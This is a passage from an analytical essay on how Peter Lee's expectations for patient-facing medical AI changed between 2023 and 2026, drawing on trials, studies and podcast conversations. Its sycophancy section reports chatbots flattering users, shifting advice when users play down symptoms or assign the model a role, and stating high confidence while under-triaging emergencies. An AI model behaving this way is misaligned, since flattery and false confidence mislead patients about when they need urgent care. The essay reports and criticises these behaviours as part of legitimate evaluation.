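A chatbot can ask patients for information they don't know to give. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to a Gemini-based chatbot with one of five sets of instructions. One set let the user lead the conversation, and the other four made the chatbot gather more information first. The chatbot was about 28 percent more accurate on average with those four sets.

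The researchers also analyzed the cases of 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The odds that SymptomAI's list of five possibilities included the right diagnosis were 2.56 times the odds for lists that doctors drew up from the same transcripts. However, the doctors could not ask their own questions, and the study relied on participants to report their diagnoses. It also did not measure whether people understood the list or went to the right place for care afterwards. The result is still encouraging for Lee because it suggests that better instructions could fix part of what went wrong in the Oxford trial.

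Microsoft's strongest results come from tests that involved no patients. In August 2025 Lee described the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, as an "AI quarterback" that consults other AI agents, including a devil's advocate that criticises the rest. Microsoft's AI team had posted a paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in July. In October 2026 Microsoft published a later study of it in *Science*. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as Microsoft AI explains in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 percent and 47 percent.

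These impressive scores are a good reason for doctors to get a second opinion from such a system. They are much weaker evidence that it would help someone typing at home, who can't order a scan and may not mention the symptom that matters. The models in the Oxford trial also named conditions well on their own, but did worse when people had to use them.

### Empathy and confidence

Patients have to decide how far to trust an answer, and a kind tone may sway them. Lee told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* had found GPT-4's answers to patients' questions about as correct as doctors' answers, and that people judged GPT-4's more empathetic by almost ten to one. That December, Fierce Healthcare reported that he cited a study, probably the same one, in which patients had done the rating.

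Some of Lee's account is wrong. John Ayers and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Licensed clinicians, not patients, rated them, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of such studies. The ten-to-one figure is accurate if it refers to the share of answers that scored at least four out of five for empathy, which was 45.1 percent for ChatGPT and 4.6 percent for physicians. The clinicians gave their opinion of each answer's quality, which is weaker evidence of correctness than checking whether the answer was right. Lee understated the results in one respect, since the clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 percent of evaluations.

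Laypeople agreed with the clinicians. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed answers from the same study to 1,454 Americans and asked them to imagine being the patient. The participants found the chatbot's answers more empathetic and trusted them more, whether or not they believed a physician had written them. But the researchers did not test whether people would trust a kind answer less if it was wrong.

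While the book was still in progress, Lee was very impressed by GPT-4's empathy. Kohane objected that some of the most popular doctors are popular for their empathy and are not necessarily the best doctors.

A chatbot's confident tone is no better as a guide. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 percent of the answers that included a rating, including all 23 answers in which they under-triaged an emergency.

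### Sycophancy

Lee admits that the book missed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Early GPT-4 had the opposite fault. It scolded Lee and argued so fiercely with Kohane about biology that Kohane trusted it more. In May 2025 Lee suspected that the later sycophancy was related to instruction-following. Developers want a model that faithfully carries out a long task, but it is hard to say how agreeable such a model should be.

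By August OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Goldberg asked Lee whether developers could turn sycophancy down like a dial. Lee doubted it. He said medicine is so inexact that some decisions will always be guesses that depend on a person's life and values, which leaves room for an AI to agree too readily. He was not sure that even superintelligence would ever completely eliminate sycophancy in medicine.

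Kohane gave an example of a prompt's wording reversing such a decision. He and his colleagues described to GPT-4 a somewhat short boy with low but not absent growth hormone. It recommended growth hormone treatment when told it was a pediatric endocrinologist, but argued against treatment when told it worked for the insurance company. Kohane thought the argument against treatment was better.

Patients rarely assign a chatbot a role, but they do ask leading questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress. Someone hoping to avoid a night in the emergency department may well add that their husband thinks it's nothing. In the ChatGPT Health study, some versions of the scenarios included family or friends playing down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases this made the triage advice much more likely to change (odds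 ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. The study did not test for sycophancy, but this is the kind of case Lee had in mind, where the right answer is uncertain and the chatbot can easily go along with the user.

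## What Lee revised between 2023 and 2026

Sycophancy is one of several things that Lee thinks the book missed. He spent much of the Revisited series assessing the book's predictions, and he covered those about patients in the April 2025 episode from Microsoft Research. He counted one clear success, the prediction that AI would empower patients directly, which had a whole chapter in the book. He thought this had come true and would become more so. The misses he named in that episode were mostly about who would turn to AI, what they would pay for, and what sort of product they would want.

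### The hit and the misses

Lee said the book had not addressed who would use AI for their health, or when. He told Farr that people have few periods in life when they are closely engaged with their own healthcare, but that women have many, such as pregnancy and menopause, and that the consumer tech industry knows how to "turn engagement into dollars". He thought families caring for elderly relatives were another closely engaged group, and a month later he added cancer patients.

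Lee was a little hard on the book here, because one of its two fictional stories is about a 90-year-old woman with several chronic conditions who lives independently with near-constant help from an AI aide. Kohane had to remind him of the story in August. Goldberg didn't accept the criticism either, and told him in May that there was obviously a market and that the real problem was the lack of good AI products for consumers.

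Farr's best example was Midi Health, a menopause company with a huge number of visits. Those visits show that women want menopause care, but not that they want to ask a chatbot. People with a chronic illness may need help just as often. In Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*, a clinician says she has suggested that some patients photograph their meals so AI can help them count carbohydrates and decide on their insulin.

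Lee's one regret about the chapter was that it didn't discuss whether people would pay a monthly or yearly fee for online health services. Farr had told him about Summer Health, a subscription service that lets her text a question about her children and get a reply from a pediatrician or pediatric nurse within minutes. Lee was interested, but the service is weak evidence that parents would pay for a chatbot, because its subscribers are paying for a human to be involved.

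Lee had also always assumed that people would want an app designed for health questions rather than a "raw" chatbot. By 2025 such apps seemed less widespread than he had expected. Since then, chatbot companies have moved some way towards his original guess by building health features into their general chatbots. But OpenAI's ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list when Sentinel Colorado (2026) described it, so the raw chatbot was still what many people had.

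Microsoft was slow to offer patients anything similar. In the autumn of 2023 it showed journalists a tool that could explain a patient's own medical record, but it did not launch Copilot Health until March 2026. MedCity News' *ChatGPT Health* (2026) asks whether the company missed its chance. Herrera's *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* (2026) reports that by October Microsoft had shifted Copilot away from general or medical use and towards business use. In 2025, Lee wondered why more wasn't happening for consumers, and Microsoft's priorities may have been part of the reason.

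### Uptake and the missing stories

In the May 2025 Microsoft Research roundtable, Goldberg told Lee that she had hoped for more visible efforts to help patients, and that their absence was by far the most frustrating thing to her. She was sure some good was happening quietly, such as instant translations of discharge instructions, but she saw no mechanism for mass adoption. Lee agreed that they had expected a lot more, particularly for consumers.

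Kohane partly disagreed, saying that people with an actual health problem were already using AI routinely because medicine was failing them. Goldberg accepted this at once, but she wanted somebody to help patients use chatbots well and to find out how it went.

Kohane was right about the amount of use. In April, deBronkart mentioned an Israeli study in which 18 percent of adults, and 25 percent of those under 25, regularly used AI for medical questions. More than 230 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and Fierce Healthcare calls healthcare OpenAI's biggest and fastest-growing use. That total could include wellness questions about things like protein shakes, and it doesn't show how many people then skipped a visit.

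In the August finale from Microsoft Research, Goldberg noted that an interviewer had asked Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, about the 50 million medical queries that Copilot and Bing receive each day. She was surprised that so much use had produced so few stories of either help or bad advice. Lee was also surprised and said he had expected many more public stories by then.

This remark and his introduction to the April episode can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the introduction, he said that "hardly a week goes by without a news story" about someone who solved a health problem with AI. Fifty million queries a day is 350 million a week, and one news story a week is very few for that many queries, even if many of them were ordinary Bing searches.

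Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) reports that people are sharing happy stories online increasingly often, and gives the example of Bethany Crystal, who woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. Unhappy stories are harder to collect, because someone whose life a chatbot saves will probably tell people about it, but someone it wrongly reassures may never find out that the advice was bad. Kohane said in August that patients have no equivalent of the Better Business Bureau where they can report that an AI got it wrong or did a great job. Without one, we could not work out how often chatbots do harm, even from thousands of good stories.

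### Equal access

Lee had doubts about equal access from the start. In 2023 he told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that technologists like him dreamed of putting the best medical information into everybody's hands equally, but he had come to realise that it wouldn't be that easy. His main worry was that AI systems are biased, like the people they learn from. He took some hope from GPT-4's ability to spot bias in other people's decisions.

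By May 2025 Lee thought that the book had underplayed bias, or that he and his co-authors hadn't understood how serious it could be. Kohane countered that nobody can measure the biases of 100,000 doctors, let alone change them, whereas researchers can measure an AI's biases cheaply and correct at least some of them.

Goldberg worried that even a perfectly unbiased chatbot would widen the gap if only well-connected, better-off people used it for their health, and she thought this was probably happening. Kohane agreed, but his example of inequality had little to do with chatbots. He cited Harvard professors who pay at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a concierge doctor, one who gives paying members easier access. Lee then changed the subject without saying whether he thought Goldberg was right.

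She was probably wrong about who uses chatbots, since TechTarget reports that patients turn to them when they can't afford a doctor, live far from one or need advice outside clinic hours. But she may well be right about who benefits most, because a Harvard professor can take a chatbot's suggestion to a concierge doctor, who will reject it if it is bad.

The gap between hopes for AI health advice and its actual use is widest in poor countries. Bill Gates discussed this advice in a Microsoft Research episode with Sébastien Bubeck, who had left Microsoft for OpenAI. Gates said it would be extremely valuable in Africa, where most people never meet a real doctor, "because you're comparing it to nothing". The Gates Foundation was funding many pilots, some for patients, such as pregnant women, and others for health workers. But the models still had to learn local languages and disease patterns,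 and Gates said nothing yet came close to an available doctor who understands local conditions.

In August Goldberg said she still wasn't seeing much use of AI among the half of humanity without decent healthcare, though the book had presented this as one of the brightest prospects. Lee said he saw it "both ways". He thought medicine was moving fast and taking AI seriously, but he kept feeling that there should be even more to see.

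### Licences, tests and trust

Someone has to decide when a chatbot is good enough for patients to rely on. Lee and his coauthors struggled with regulation more than anything else in their book, and Goldberg says they "totally punted".

One proposal is to license AI as countries license doctors. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine told Lee about an article by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, who asked whether generative AI should have to complete training, pass tests and report on its performance. Lee had rejected the idea while writing the book, and in May 2025 he was still sceptical. He argued that a medical licensing exam tests only a small part of what makes someone safe to treat patients. Examiners assume that the candidate is a human being who cares about life, has some common sense and knows how to study, but they can't assume this of a machine that passes the same exam.

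This is a good argument against treating GPT-4 as qualified because it passed a doctor's exam. It is a less convincing argument against licensing, because a regulator could test directly for the things that examiners take for granted in people. Kohane suggested something similar. Hospitals don't let new doctors work unsupervised just because they passed an exam, and he thought an AI could likewise be allowed to work unsupervised after doing a task well a thousand times. In August he predicted that AIs would enter clinics much as residents do. His plan would suit a hospital, where senior doctors can watch the AI work, better than a patient's home. The company may also replace the model before anyone has finished assessing it. Goldberg pointed out that a rule that makes sense today may not in six months.

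Lee was blunter about testing. When Goldberg asked whether the big AI companies were watching for harm from their models, Lee said the best evaluation available for the book had been a score on the medical licensing exam. "Evaluation hasn't gotten that much deeper in the last two years," he said, and called this a big issue.

Lee gives every new model a test of his own. He describes an imaginary patient and proposes a list of possible diagnoses that deliberately includes a textbook error and leaves something out. He wants to know whether the model can find the two mistakes and, above all, whether it will tell him he is wrong. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o praised the creativity of his list. This clever test is closer to what a patient needs than an exam score, because patients also bring their own wrong ideas to a chatbot. But Lee writes the case like a clinician, with examination findings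 and laboratory results, and he already knows the answer.

Lee became more hopeful within weeks. After recording the conversation with Gates and Bubeck, he added that OpenAI had released HealthBench and Microsoft Research had released ADeLe, two AI evaluations that he said were closer to everyday tasks in healthcare and research. Both companies also sold the models. The Oxford trial was better evidence about patients, because laypeople took part. The researchers had already run it when Lee complained, but they didn't publish the results until 2026.

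Evaluation has become more thorough since May 2025, with mixed results. Lee's prediction that machines will take over many of doctors' skills looks stronger after the *Science* study that Microsoft AI described in October 2026, at least for diagnosis in simulated cases, but the Oxford trial was much less encouraging. Microsoft has consulted more than 230 physicians from over 24 countries on Copilot Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* (2026). Their advice should improve the product, but it can't show what patients will do with it. Lee has not said what error rate he would accept for a patient who uses a chatbot alone.

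Lee raised a different doubt in May 2025, when he wondered "whether we will ever view a machine as an authority figure". Many people apparently do already, and the experiment by Ruben and colleagues also suggests that they do. Kohane said in August that he was surprised by how many people were willing to trust AI as a mental health counsellor, which his own mother would never have tolerated.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their health chatbots are no substitute for professional care, and Microsoft says Copilot Health "doesn't replace your doctor". That advice suits people who have a doctor but is less useful to those who don't. The bigger danger for patients is that they will trust chatbots before anyone has shown that this trust is justified, whereas Lee treated trust as something machines might fail to earn.

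### From patients to the health system

The main change in Lee's view was that he expected AI to take longer to empower patients, though if anything he hoped for more from it than before. In 2023, when the Institute for Healthcare Improvement asked what excited him most about AI in healthcare, he talked about people feeling more empowered. In April 2025 he called patient empowerment "still emerging" and said it could be the most important long-term impact of the new age of AI.

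By the summer of 2025, Lee had also added sycophancy to his list of risks, decided that the book underplayed bias, and found hallucination harder to fix than he had expected. He made these revisions openly, but he never concluded that patients should rely on chatbots less.

He was also becoming more interested in the health system than in the individual patient. In August he criticised the book, and himself, for fixating on individual doctors, nurses and patients and never looking at the whole system. When the three authors each named a hope for the next two years, Kohane wanted AI agents that act only on the patient's behalf, and Goldberg agreed. Lee hoped that the digital data doctors and nurses painfully record would become useful in patient care.

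His interview on Lifers with Christina Farr in March 2026 went further in this direction. The published topics include the decline of medical subspecialties, the replacement of administrative jobs, and cutting the "coordination drag" that slows patients' progress through the system. None mentions patients who consult a chatbot on their own. One topic is the risk that AI scribes will upcode, or record a visit in a way that earns a higher payment. Ten months earlier, Lee had told his coauthors that a human scribe invented a problem with wearing a COVID mask so that insurance would cover the removal of a growth on his cheek. He strongly suspected that an AI scribe would not have done this. Kohane warned him that hospitals losing money would find ways to make AI scribes do it.

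Lee announced his departure from Microsoft in the autumn of 2026 and told *Fortune* that he plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI. When Herrera asked what racing has in common with healthcare, Lee said that in both, very well-trained people work together to make important decisions quickly with too little information, and the question is how to add AI so that it helps rather than distracts. That description fits a hospital team far better than a patient alone with a phone, though it would be unfair to read much into a remark about motor racing.
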